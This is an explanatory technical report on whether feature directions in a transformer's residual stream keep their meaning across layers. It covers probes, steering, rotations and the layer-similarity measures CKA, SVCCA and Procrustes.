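# Do feature directions keep their meaning across the layers of a transformer?

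## What it means for a direction to persist

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A small model might have 12 layers and a large one 80 or more. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding converts each vector into a score for every possible next token.

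Researchers who study the vectors passed between a transformer's layers often find that one direction in the vector space corresponds to one recognisable property of the text, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable. All layers work on vectors of the same length, so a direction found at layer 10 can also be tested at layer 30, where it sometimes stands for the same thing. But "the same thing" covers several claims, and some can be true while others are false, so two results that look contradictory may both be right.

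### The residual stream

Each layer contains two blocks. An attention block moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. It computes an output and adds it. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, put one layer into two lines, with h_ℓ for the vector after layer ℓ:

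b_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attention(LayerNorm(h_(ℓ−1)))

h_ℓ = b_ℓ + MLP(LayerNorm(b_ℓ))

LayerNorm rescales the vector each block takes as input but doesn't change the running total. Substituting each line into the next shows that the vector after any layer is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all blocks so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel. A block writes to the stream by adding a vector. Later blocks read from it, each through its own linear map, which picks up some directions and ignores others. *Talking Heads* describes an example in two language models, where some layers write features into subspaces of only a few dimensions that later layers read.

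What a block adds to the residual stream stays there until a later block adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some blocks do this. Certain feed-forward neurons have output weights that point nearly opposite to their input weights, so they may detect a vector and add its negative.

### Finding a direction

A feature is a property that the model represents. A direction is a unit vector that carries the feature at some layer. The two need separate names because the whole dispute is over whether one feature can change carriers. (Single coordinates matter less than directions, since one could turn the entire space, along with every matrix that touches it, without altering what the model does.)

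The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average each group's vectors at a chosen layer, and take the difference between the two means. The result, scaled to unit length, is the difference-of-means direction. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict the property from the vectors at one layer. The weights w of a linear probe also form a direction, and the probe's score for a vector h is the dot product w·h.

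These two directions generally differ, even at a single layer. The mean difference Δμ gives the position of one group's average relative to the other's. A good probe must also discount directions along which the members of each group vary widely. Under standard assumptions, the best linear probe is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the groups. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a range of directions between Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ in three language models. They tested which direction best detected truthfulness or sentiment, and which best changed the model's behaviour for a fixed amount of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for changing behaviour was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection was.

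If later blocks add variance along new directions, Σ in the formula changes, and so does the direction of the best probe, even though the mean difference stays the same.

Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to name the property first. It is a network that learns to rebuild one layer's vectors from a dictionary with many more entries than the vectors have dimensions, under a penalty that keeps nearly all entries at zero for any given input. Its encoder maps a vector h to activations z = α(W_enc h + b_enc), where α is a nonlinearity, and its decoder rebuilds h as W_dec z + b_dec. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has an encoder vector that detects it and a decoder vector that it contributes to the rebuilt activation. Xu, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, take the normalized decoder vector as the feature's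 direction. They also warn that SAE training is partly random, so two SAEs for the same model can learn different features. The "feature drift" in their paper is a change over training, and Dimakopoulos and colleagues study changes under fine-tuning, whereas this report concerns changes between the layers of one finished model.

### Comparing two directions

The usual measure of agreement between two directions is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, because the squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1 and so average 1/d each. The standard deviation is 0.036 for d = 768, the width of a small model, and 0.016 for d = 4096. A cosine of 0.1 in 4096 dimensions is therefore about six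 standard deviations above the chance average, yet projecting one direction onto the other keeps only 1% of its squared length. Two directions can therefore agree much better than chance and still be far from the same.

This baseline assumes that vectors spread evenly over all dimensions, but real activations don't. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer models with a 768-dimensional residual stream and found that the layers before the answer forms used about 25 effective dimensions. Random vectors with that spread would reach cosines of around 0.2 (1/√25) by chance.

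Every direction is an estimate, so a cosine of 1.0 is not a fair standard for agreement. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, split each concept's texts in half and estimated the difference-of-means direction on each half at the same layer. The mean cosine between the two estimates was 0.970 across seven models, but only 0.760 in an eighth, gemma-2-2b. This level is called the noise floor, although it works as a ceiling, because even a direction that did not change between two layers would score no higher.

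### Four questions

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, across layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The stated ground is that "directions at different depths live in a shared space and are comparable". As arithmetic this is correct. One can take the cosine of any two vectors of equal length. Whether the later layers treat the direction as the earlier ones did is another matter, and it is the one that counts for anyone who describes the stream as a memory shared by all layers, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does. At least four questions need separate answers:

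1. Is the vector that a block wrote still in the sum?
2. Does a direction estimated afresh at a later layer match the earlier one?
3. Does a readout fitted at one layer, such as a probe, work on vectors from another?
4. Does adding the direction have the same effect on the output at another layer?

Call them survival, match, readout and effect.

Strictly speaking, a term never leaves the sum that makes up the residual stream, but later writes can cancel it, changing the net amount along the original direction.

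Most published figures on drift measure match. Henry compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the stretches of layers in which the concept becomes separable, and found a mean cosine of 0.285 over 29 models and 17 concepts, far below 0.970. Henry calls the change a rotation but cautions that each layer's direction is estimated independently, so the word describes a difference between estimates rather than a movement anyone has observed.

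A probe trained at one layer can work at another even when the two layers' probe directions are only moderately similar. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports probes for a model's preferences, one per layer, each tested on the activations of the other layers. Probes from early layers were nearly at right angles to those from late layers and transferred poorly. Each probe from the later part of the network predicted well at the other layers in that part, although the cosine similarities between these probes were as low as about 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

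Showing that a direction has an effect requires an intervention, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed the information a probe had identified and then measured the model's behaviour. The probe's performance did not necessarily reflect how much the task depended on that information.

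### Two hard cases

Suppose the block at layer 5 adds a unit vector u when the text is a question, and nothing otherwise. The block at layer 12 detects u and adds 2v, where v is a unit vector at right angles to u. No block removes u, so after layer 12 the residual stream for questions differs from the stream for other texts by u + 2v.

The component written along u is unchanged. Yet a fresh difference-of-means estimate at layer 13 gives (u + 2v)/√5, whose cosine with u is 1/√5, or about 0.45. Someone who saw only this cosine would conclude that the feature had rotated by 63 degrees. The old probe, which computes u·h, works as well as before, because 2v adds nothing to its score. A probe that uses the layer-13 direction does worse at layer 6, where the gap between questions and other texts is only a fifth of its layer-13 size. A threshold set halfway across the layer-13 gap would classify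 every text at layer 6 as a non-question. If the blocks after layer 12 read only v, the effect of adding u also depends on the layer. Adding it at layer 6 changes the output through the copying block, but adding it at layer 13 does nothing.

So the same feature has persisted by the tests of survival and early-to-late readout, has partly drifted by the test of match, and has lost its effect. By the same arithmetic, Henry's average cosine of 0.285 does not by itself rule out that every original write is intact. Later blocks could produce that value by adding an orthogonal copy about 3.4 times as strong.

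A vector's length helps distinguish rotation from addition. Turning u towards v until the cosine with u is 0.45 would keep the vector's length at 1 and cut its component along u to 0.45. Adding 2v to u gives the same cosine but leaves that component at 1 and increases the length to 2.24. Oskin looked for this difference in the layers where the model's final prediction takes shape. The best-fitting rotation of the earlier state captured 38% of the change, 64% of the later state was content that the rotation did not supply, and the vectors grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can produce. Oskin concludes that the model adds the answer to the older content and carries both forward. The evidence comes from a single author's work on small models and concerns the whole state of the stream, so it supports the copying account for predictions more than for any one named feature.

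In the other case, layer 5 writes u as before, but no block copies it. Blocks 6 to 10 read u, but no later block does, and neither does the unembedding. At layer 20 the write is still there, a fresh estimate matches the old direction up to noise, and the old probe still works, but adding u at that layer doesn't change the model's output.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses in a vision transformer fine-tuned to count objects. A vision transformer processes patches of an image in place of words. They ran the model on two images, copied the vector at one position from one run into the other, and checked whether the predicted count changed, a technique called activation patching. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the patches that held objects with over 90% accuracy, but replacing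 their vectors no longer changed the predicted count. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but replacing the vectors did change the count. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that by the final layers, attention has stopped carrying information from these patches to the position that gives the answer. Because they fitted a new probe at each layer, the experiment doesn't show that the direction stayed the same across layers.

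Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, explain that the residual stream copies information forward, so a feature written early remains readable even when nothing later uses it. Their main result doesn't quite follow that rule. They tested whether Llama-3.3-70B Instruct, an 80-layer language model, represents how expert its conversation partner is. A probe did best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against a chance level of 25%, and fell to near chance by layer 40. They then took two dialogues that differed in one speaker's expertise and added the difference between their activations at a chosen layer. At layer 8 this moved a readout at the last layer by 1% of the full amount, and at layer 36 by 86%. Part of that rise is guaranteed, because adding the difference at the readout layer must score about 100%. The 1% is more informative because it comes from the layer where the probe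 did best. The data are 28 synthetic dialogues in one model, so they only weakly support any general claim about depth.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Survival depends on the architecture and the weights, which determine which directions each block reads and writes and whether a later write cancels an earlier one. Cosines between concept directions estimated at different layers give evidence about match, as do pairings of SAE latents across layers. Similarity scores for whole layers are weaker evidence because they compare many directions at once and can miss a change in any one of them. Applying a probe trained at one layer to another layer tests the readout, and decoding an early layer with the final unembedding tests the model's own readout. Only interventions test effect, such as adding a direction at several layers, patching, or running the layers in a different order.

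## What the transformer's architecture allows and predicts

In the copying example above, a later block moved a feature's estimated direction by 63 degrees and left the original write alone. What else a transformer can do to a direction depends largely on the skip path, the route by which the residual stream passes each layer unchanged. Let h_ℓ be the stream after layer ℓ, and w_ℓ everything the next layer adds to it, attention and feed-forward writes together. Then

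h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + w_ℓ

The residual stream's component along a unit vector u therefore changes only when a layer's output has a nonzero component along u, and it does not decay or leak into neighbouring directions between layers.

Elhage and colleagues use this to measure how strongly one layer feeds another without estimating any direction. If the earlier layer writes through a matrix W_out and the later one reads through W_in, the product W_in W_out describes the direct connection between them, however many layers lie in between. They call its entries virtual weights. If the product is near zero, the earlier layer's output has little direct effect on the later layer. This can easily happen with attention heads, because each head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions and two heads can use subspaces that don't overlap.

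The same paper gives a reason to doubt that most writes survive for long. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons for every dimension have already written to the stream, and 100 more have yet to read from it. With so many neurons sharing each dimension, a model could benefit from clearing content that no later layer needs. Besides the deleting neurons mentioned earlier, Elhage and colleagues point to attention heads that may do the same job. These heads mostly attend to their own token and write back roughly the negative of what they read. The weights alone don't show how often deletion happens on real text.

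### A write's shrinking share

Even if the amount along u stays fixed, its share of the stream shrinks as later writes raise the stream's norm (length). A unit write has a share of 0.1 when the norm is 10 and 0.025 when the norm is 40. Every block reads a normalized copy of the stream. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, and the older LayerNorm subtracts the mean coordinate first. Both give the block a vector of standard length, so the write is a quarter as strong at norm 40 as it was at norm 10. All early writes shrink by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same, and a later block can compensate with larger reading weights.

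Adding a write w to the stream h tends to lengthen it, because ‖h + w‖² = ‖h‖² + 2h·w + ‖w‖². Even a write at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and only one with a large enough component in the opposite direction shortens it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) works out a simple case in which L layers each write an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared norm is then L, so the next layer needs a write of length about √L to overwrite what is there. Writes that point along the stream lengthen it faster. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, note that early in training, when layers mostly write along the original embedding, the norm can grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

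The norm grows at different rates in different trained models. Over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analysed, it grew 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small (11% per layer), 4.4-fold in Qwen3-8B-Base (33% per layer) and only 1.5-fold in Gemma-2-2B (8% per layer). At 33% growth per layer, a write loses a quarter of its share with every layer. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410m the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers hardly change it, so a write made in the middle should keep most of its share until the end.

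Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the ratio of the length of each layer's write to that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. They also measured the cosine between each write and the stream it was added to. The cosine was positive for a short stretch near the start, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and then positive. A negative cosine means the write partly cancels what is already in the stream, so they describe a change from erasing features to strengthening them. If that is right, most erasure happens in the first half. But the cosine is taken with the whole stream, so it can't show which features are erased, or whether a layer that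 erases an old feature also writes a new one at right angles to the stream.

It is less clear why late writes fall behind. Csordás et al. and Figliolia and Millidge both attribute this to weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. A block's input always has the same length, so the block needs larger weights to write longer vectors. However, normalization also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor called the gain. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests that models get their long late writes mainly from these gains. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that the gains in LLaMA-2 7B change with depth in both size and direction, regularly enough to encode depth. Two layers can therefore weight the same stream direction differently before it reaches their matrices.

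Normalization also makes exact deletion difficult. To cancel one unit along u, a block must write −1 along u, but its input contains only that unit divided by the norm, which is 1/40 at norm 40 and 1/50 at norm 50. A block that multiplies this value by −40 cancels the unit exactly at norm 40. At norm 50 it leaves 0.2, and at norm 30 it overshoots, leaving −0.33. Figliolia and Millidge note that normalization discards each token's norm, so a block can match it only on average. This suggests that models outweigh many old writes with larger new ones instead of removing them.

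The stream's large norm also makes neighbouring layers look alike, whatever happens to their features. Adding a vector of length 1 to a stream of norm 40 turns the stream by at most 1.4 degrees. But if the stream already held one unit of a feature along u, and the new vector adds a copy of that feature along v, at right angles to u, the feature's estimated direction turns by 45 degrees. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* reports small angles between successive stream vectors in most middle layers of Pythia-410m, which is compatible with either large or small drift in individual features.

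### One rotation for the whole stack

A cosine between directions from two layers is informative only if the layers' coordinates are comparable. They are comparable within one model. The proof starts with a rotation R, a matrix that preserves all lengths and angles, so RᵀR is the identity. It replaces the embedding E with RE, every writing matrix W_out with RW_out, every reading matrix W_in with W_inRᵀ, and the unembedding U with URᵀ.

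The stream now starts as Rh_0. If it is Rh_ℓ after some layer, the next layer reads W_inRᵀRh_ℓ = W_inh_ℓ, as before, so it does the same computation and writes Rw_ℓ. The stream becomes Rh_ℓ + Rw_ℓ = Rh_(ℓ+1), and the argument repeats up to the top. There the unembedding returns URᵀRh_n = Uh_n, so the model's outputs are the same even though the stream's coordinates have changed.

If the rotation R_ℓ differs from layer to layer, the stream after layer ℓ is R_ℓh_ℓ, and after the next layer it should be R_(ℓ+1)h_ℓ + R_(ℓ+1)w_ℓ. The writing matrix can supply the second term. To supply the first, the skip path would have to multiply R_ℓh_ℓ by R_(ℓ+1)R_ℓᵀ, but it passes R_ℓh_ℓ on unchanged, so the construction works only if R_(ℓ+1) = R_ℓ.

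All the layers of a model share one arbitrary basis. Applying a rotation R to the whole model turns a direction u from layer 10 and a direction v from layer 30 together, so their cosine stays the same because (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v. Two separately trained models each have their own arbitrary basis, so a raw cosine between their directions depends on an arbitrary relative rotation. Oskin, for instance, found the frames of two training runs nearly at right angles.

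Normalization slightly restricts the choice of R. A rotation preserves a vector's length, so it doesn't change the number RMSNorm divides by, but a map that stretched some directions would. The gains scale coordinates differently, but they are a fixed multiplication, so one can merge them into the reading matrix before rotating. LayerNorm also removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), so R must leave that direction in place and is free only in the other d − 1 dimensions.

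Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the rotation on a 200-million-parameter model that used RMSNorm with a single gain. Random rotations changed its test loss of about 3.02 by far less than training from a different random start would. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both learned as well as an ordinary transformer. The second result doesn't contradict the proof, because that model's skip path was still the identity and its weights adapted to the rotations during training, whereas adding unrelated rotations to a finished model would scramble it.

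Although the function has no preferred basis, training favours some coordinates. In a model of the same size with ordinary LayerNorm, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. In large models, such outlier coordinates can reach 20 times the size of any other. If training favoured no basis, a large feature would spread over all coordinates. The 2023 experiments ruled out LayerNorm as the cause and made rounding errors unlikely. The remaining candidate is Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the basis in which it works. The outliers nearly disappeared in the model where every read and write had its own rotation, which suggests that the layers build them up together. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence implicating Adam is provisional.

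*Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that individual coordinates show strong continuity from layer to layer, despite the lack of a privileged basis. The skip path copies every coordinate forward in any basis, so this continuity would also appear in a rotated model and is not evidence of a privileged basis.

The unembedding also constrains late layers, which have to represent their answers in directions it can read, but it leaves thousands of other dimensions unconstrained. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, studied 18 models of 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that variation between prompts is organised around the unembedding direction of the token the model is about to predict. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the region closest to this direction has fewer than 20 effective dimensions and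 doesn't grow with the width of the model.

### How a layer can still turn the frame

The skip path can't rotate the stream, but a layer can, if what it writes depends in the right way on what it reads. Suppose the write is roughly a linear function of the stream, w ≈ Ah, once the averages of both have been subtracted. Then

h_(ℓ+1) ≈ (I + A)h_ℓ

where I is the identity. Any invertible matrix M is the product QS of an orthogonal matrix Q and a symmetric matrix S that only stretches space along perpendicular axes. Q is the polar factor of M, and for M = I + A it gives the layer's turn. (An orthogonal matrix can also reflect, but the cases below involve only rotations.)

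Whether I + A rotates the stream depends on the structure of A, which is the sum of a symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. If A is symmetric and doesn't write strongly enough against the stream to reverse it, I + A only stretches, and Q is the identity. The antisymmetric part pushes every vector h in a direction perpendicular to h, since h·Kh = 0.

A case with two dimensions shows the mechanism. Let A have zeros on the diagonal, −0.55 in the upper right corner and 0.55 in the lower left. The layer then reads the amount along u and writes 0.55 times as much along v, and it reads the amount along v and writes −0.55 times as much along u. A unit vector along u becomes u + 0.55v. It has turned by arctan 0.55, about 29 degrees, and its length is √(1 + 0.55²), or 1.14. (Oskin measured a turn of about this size per layer.) After one layer the component along u is still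 exactly 1, as it was in the copying example. If the following layers do the same, that changes:

| Layers passed | Amount along u | Amount along v | Norm | Angle from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.14 | 29° |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.30 | 58° |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.48 | 1.49 | 86° |

The second layer reads the 0.55 along v and writes −0.30 along u, which cancels part of what was first written there. After three layers, almost nothing remains along u. A probe fitted to u would detect almost no signal, even though every layer has only added vectors and the skip path has copied everything unchanged.

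A layer can also copy in one direction only, reading u and writing 0.55v without reading v. After one such layer, a feature that started on u has turned by 29 degrees and has a norm of 1.14, just as in the rotation case. After three, it is u + 1.65v, so it has turned by 59 degrees while the amount along u is still 1. A feature that started on v hasn't moved, so the angle between the two features has shrunk from 90 degrees to 31. Under the rotation, both features turned together and stayed at right angles. Telling a rotation from one-way copying therefore requires following several directions at once, or one direction over several layers.

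The detailed measurements of how antisymmetric A is come from Oskin's small models, where the antisymmetric part's share of A was between 0.675 and 0.687, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. A layer reads and writes through separate matrices, and nothing in the design makes their combined effect symmetric, so some turning is the default. The angle also depends on how large A is relative to the identity, so a layer with small writes can turn the frame very little even when A is strongly antisymmetric.

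Oskin traces part of the asymmetry to the layer's nonlinearity by comparing A with the layer's average local slope. The two must agree if stream vectors follow a Gaussian distribution. Their cosine was 0.44 on real vectors and 0.98 on artificial Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. Switching to the Gaussian vectors changed the direction of the antisymmetric part by about 65 degrees but reduced its size by less than a fifth. The nonlinearity therefore seems to affect which way the frame turns more than how far it turns.

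A single matrix A is at best an average over inputs. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that, for any one input sequence, freezing the nonlinear terms of models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 reduces the whole computation to a set of matrices, with a relative error of about one in a million. But the matrices differ for every sequence and don't hold even for inputs close to the original. The set also includes a separate matrix for each token, because attention brings in content from other positions, and Ah leaves out that content. A feature that appears only in certain texts may therefore turn differently from the frame as a whole.

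### Designs that change the skip path

All of this assumes that the skip path copies the stream with a weight of 1. Several recent designs don't copy it this way, mainly to stop late layers from losing influence.

Figliolia and Millidge separate the stream's direction from its norm. Their layers remove the part of each write that points along the stream and scale the rest to the current norm, so a write mainly rotates the stream. They report lower training loss than for standard models, with the largest gains in the deepest ones. But this weakens early writes. If every layer's write is perpendicular to the stream and a fifth of its current length, each layer multiplies the share of all older writes by 1/√1.04, leaving them with 38% of their original share after 50 layers. In a standard stream that starts at norm 5 and receives 50 perpendicular writes of length 1, they would keep 58%.

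Hyper-connections replace the single stream with several parallel streams and mix them with learned weights. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) compares them with other designs. Since the mixing combines whole streams, a write along u stays along u, but the amount in each stream changes. If two streams each keep 0.9 of their own content and receive 0.1 of the other's at every layer, a unit write to one of them becomes 0.55 in that stream and 0.45 in the other after ten layers, which still totals 1. If each stream kept 0.9 and received nothing, only 0.35 would remain. An unconstrained mixing matrix can therefore erase a write without any block writing in the opposite direction, or it can amplify the write. The manifold-constrained version, mHC, limits which mixing matrices a model can learn, and any limit that makes each column sum to 1 preserves the total exactly.

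Attention residuals go further and give up the running sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) credits them to the Kimi team, which calls the shrinking share of each layer dilution. In the formula that *Depth Memory* (2026) gives, the input to layer ℓ is

a_ℓ = α_(ℓ,0)v_0 + α_(ℓ,1)v_1 + … + α_(ℓ,ℓ−1)v_(ℓ−1)

where v_0 is the token's embedding and the other v's are the stored outputs of earlier layers. The weights α are positive and sum to 1, and each layer computes its own from a learned query and the stored vectors. A write can thus be nearly absent from one layer's input and prominent in the next. Say layer 5 writes a feature along u and layer 12 writes it again along v, with equal lengths. If layer 20 weights the two outputs 0.1 and 0.4, and layer 21 weights them 0.4 and 0.1, the feature's direction differs by 62 degrees between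 the two inputs, although both stored writes are intact. In a standard stream, a turn like that between neighbouring layers would need a new write.

None of these designs rotates what earlier layers wrote to the stream, since each multiplies whole vectors by single numbers. Oskin tested a skip path that does rotate it, applying a fixed quarter-turn R to the entire stream in the middle of a 12-layer model, both during and after training. Training also included a penalty that shaped the stream's angle to the output. Seven of eight such models trained successfully and reached about the quality of ordinary ones. R sends every vector to one at right angles to itself, so a feature that passes through R intact has a cosine of 0 with its earlier direction. Multiplying the later direction by Rᵀ brings the cosine back to 1.

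## Comparing whole layers with CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes

Oskin's quarter-turn is easy to undo if you have the matrix. In an ordinary model, nobody knows in advance whether the frame has turned, and testing features one at a time requires labelled texts for each feature. Three common methods, CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes, compare whole layers without labels, though only Procrustes can detect a turn. All three start by running the model on n tokens and stacking the residual-stream vectors from one layer into a matrix X, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. Another layer gives a matrix Y for the same tokens. Both matrices are then centred by subtracting each column's mean.

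### CKA compares relations between tokens

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a way to compare neural networks. CKA never compares a vector at one layer with a vector at the other. It takes the dot product of every pair of tokens within a layer, which gives an n × n table XXᵀ for one layer and YYᵀ for the other, and computes the cosine between the two tables. This cosine is linear CKA. For centred X and Y it equals

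CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖_F² / (‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the later layer's vectors are the earlier layer's vectors rotated by R, so that Y = XR. Then YYᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the two tables are identical and CKA is exactly 1 for any rotation R. If R is a quarter-turn, every direction is at a right angle to its old position, so the cosine between a feature's directions at the two layers is 0. CKA also ignores uniform scaling, because multiplying Y by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

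Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances to compare separately trained networks, whose bases are unrelated. Within one transformer, all layers share a basis, so a rotation matters to any probe or later block that reads fixed directions, and CKA can't detect it. High CKA between two layers is evidence that the tokens have kept their relations to each other, but the features may still have changed direction. CKA also doesn't identify which features two representations share, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out.

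### SVCCA allows any linear map

An older method ignores even more. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, combined singular value decomposition with canonical correlation analysis (CCA):

1. Find the directions along which each layer's activations vary most, and keep enough of them to account for 99% of the variance. The rest, they argue, is mostly noise.
2. Look for a weighted sum of X's remaining directions and a weighted sum of Y's whose values correlate as strongly as possible across the tokens. Then look for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the pairs already found, and continue until the smaller set runs out.
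3. Average the correlations.

If two layers differ only by an invertible linear map, step 2 can choose weights that undo it, so the average correlation is 1 whether the map rotates, stretches or skews the space. The same holds for the full method only if the map doesn't change which directions step 1 keeps. High scores between neighbouring layers of a transformer are therefore unsurprising. If a layer's write were an exact linear function of its input, w = Ah, the layer's output would be (I + A)h, and CCA would be 1 whenever I + A is invertible. Real layers aren't linear, but Oskin (2026) estimates in *Through the Looking Glass* that three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear map of its input.

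CCA also requires a lot of data. Kornblith and colleagues prove that once the layers have as many independent dimensions as there are tokens, any measure with this invariance gives every pair of layers the same score. This happens because a weighted sum of that many independent dimensions can reproduce any pattern of values across the tokens. Comparing layers that are 4,096 dimensions wide therefore requires well over 4,096 tokens, unless step 1 discards most of the dimensions.

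### Procrustes fits a rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes fit keeps the information that CKA and CCA discard. It finds the rotation (or reflection) R that brings X as close as possible to Y by minimizing ‖XR − Y‖_F. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, the solution is R = UVᵀ. The distance between R and the identity shows how far the directions turned as a group. The remainder, XR − Y, contains whatever a rotation can't produce, such as new content or stretching. When Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers as a check, the fit attributed the whole change to rotation.

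These measures give different results for the two mechanisms described in the previous section. In the rotation case, two features started on u and v, and three layers rotated them together by 86 degrees. In the one-way case, three layers copied u's feature onto v and left v's feature where it was. The results in the table below are for features that vary independently and by equal amounts, and the Procrustes fit can rescale all vectors by one common factor.

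| Measure | Rotation | One-way copying |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine for the feature that started on u | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Cosine for the feature that started on v | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Average canonical correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Turn according to Procrustes | 86° | 40° |
| Share of the later layer's variance that the fit misses | 0% | 29% |

Canonical correlations are the same in both cases. CKA is perfect for the rotation, even though both features lost their directions, and lower for the copying, even though one feature didn't move. It is lower because the copying brought the two directions closer together, which changed the relations between tokens. Procrustes gives the right answer for the rotation. For the copying it gives 40 degrees, although one feature turned by 59 degrees and the other didn't turn, and only the 29% remainder indicates that a single rotation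 describes the change poorly.

### Blocks of similar layers

Even so, many comparisons of layers rely on CKA or plain cosine similarity. Researchers compute a score for every pair of layers and display the scores as a square grid, where consecutive layers that are similar appear as a block along the diagonal.

Early comparisons used image classifiers. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers of two networks during training with their final versions, and found that those near the input settled first. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match the layers of networks that started from different random weights, which earlier measures had failed to do. Peng (2019) reported that in one very deep network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one, and accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

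The matching test counts how often a layer's most similar counterpart in the other network is at the same depth. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies it to the residual streams of GPT-2 models. Because the networks have separate bases, a measure must ignore rotation to do well on this test. Success on it is therefore no reason to trust CKA to measure drift within one model.

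*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) measured plain cosine similarity between layers of GPT-2 on a sequence of 512 random tokens. The cosine between the starting vectors and those at any later layer was close to 0, and the average norm grew 10.9-fold in the first layer and 110-fold by the last. The paper concludes that the first layer changes the embeddings dramatically, but the growth in norm alone would produce most of this effect. If the first layer kept the starting vector intact and added only perpendicular content, a 10.9-fold growth would still reduce the cosine to 1/10.9, or about 0.09.

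Later layers change less abruptly. *CAST* (2025) reports clear boundaries between early, middle and late blocks of layers in language models. It used CKA with an RBF kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used linear CKA on LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Nearby layers were more similar than distant ones by both CKA and cosine similarity, and the paper describes the path through the layers as smooth. The papers differ on how sharp the boundaries are, but they also used different kernels and kinds of model.

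Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, also identify three phases. At each layer, they train a map that predicts the next token from the residual stream, take the map's k dominant directions, and compare the subspaces these directions span across layers. This comparison can detect a rotation that moves the subspace, but not one that only moves directions within it.

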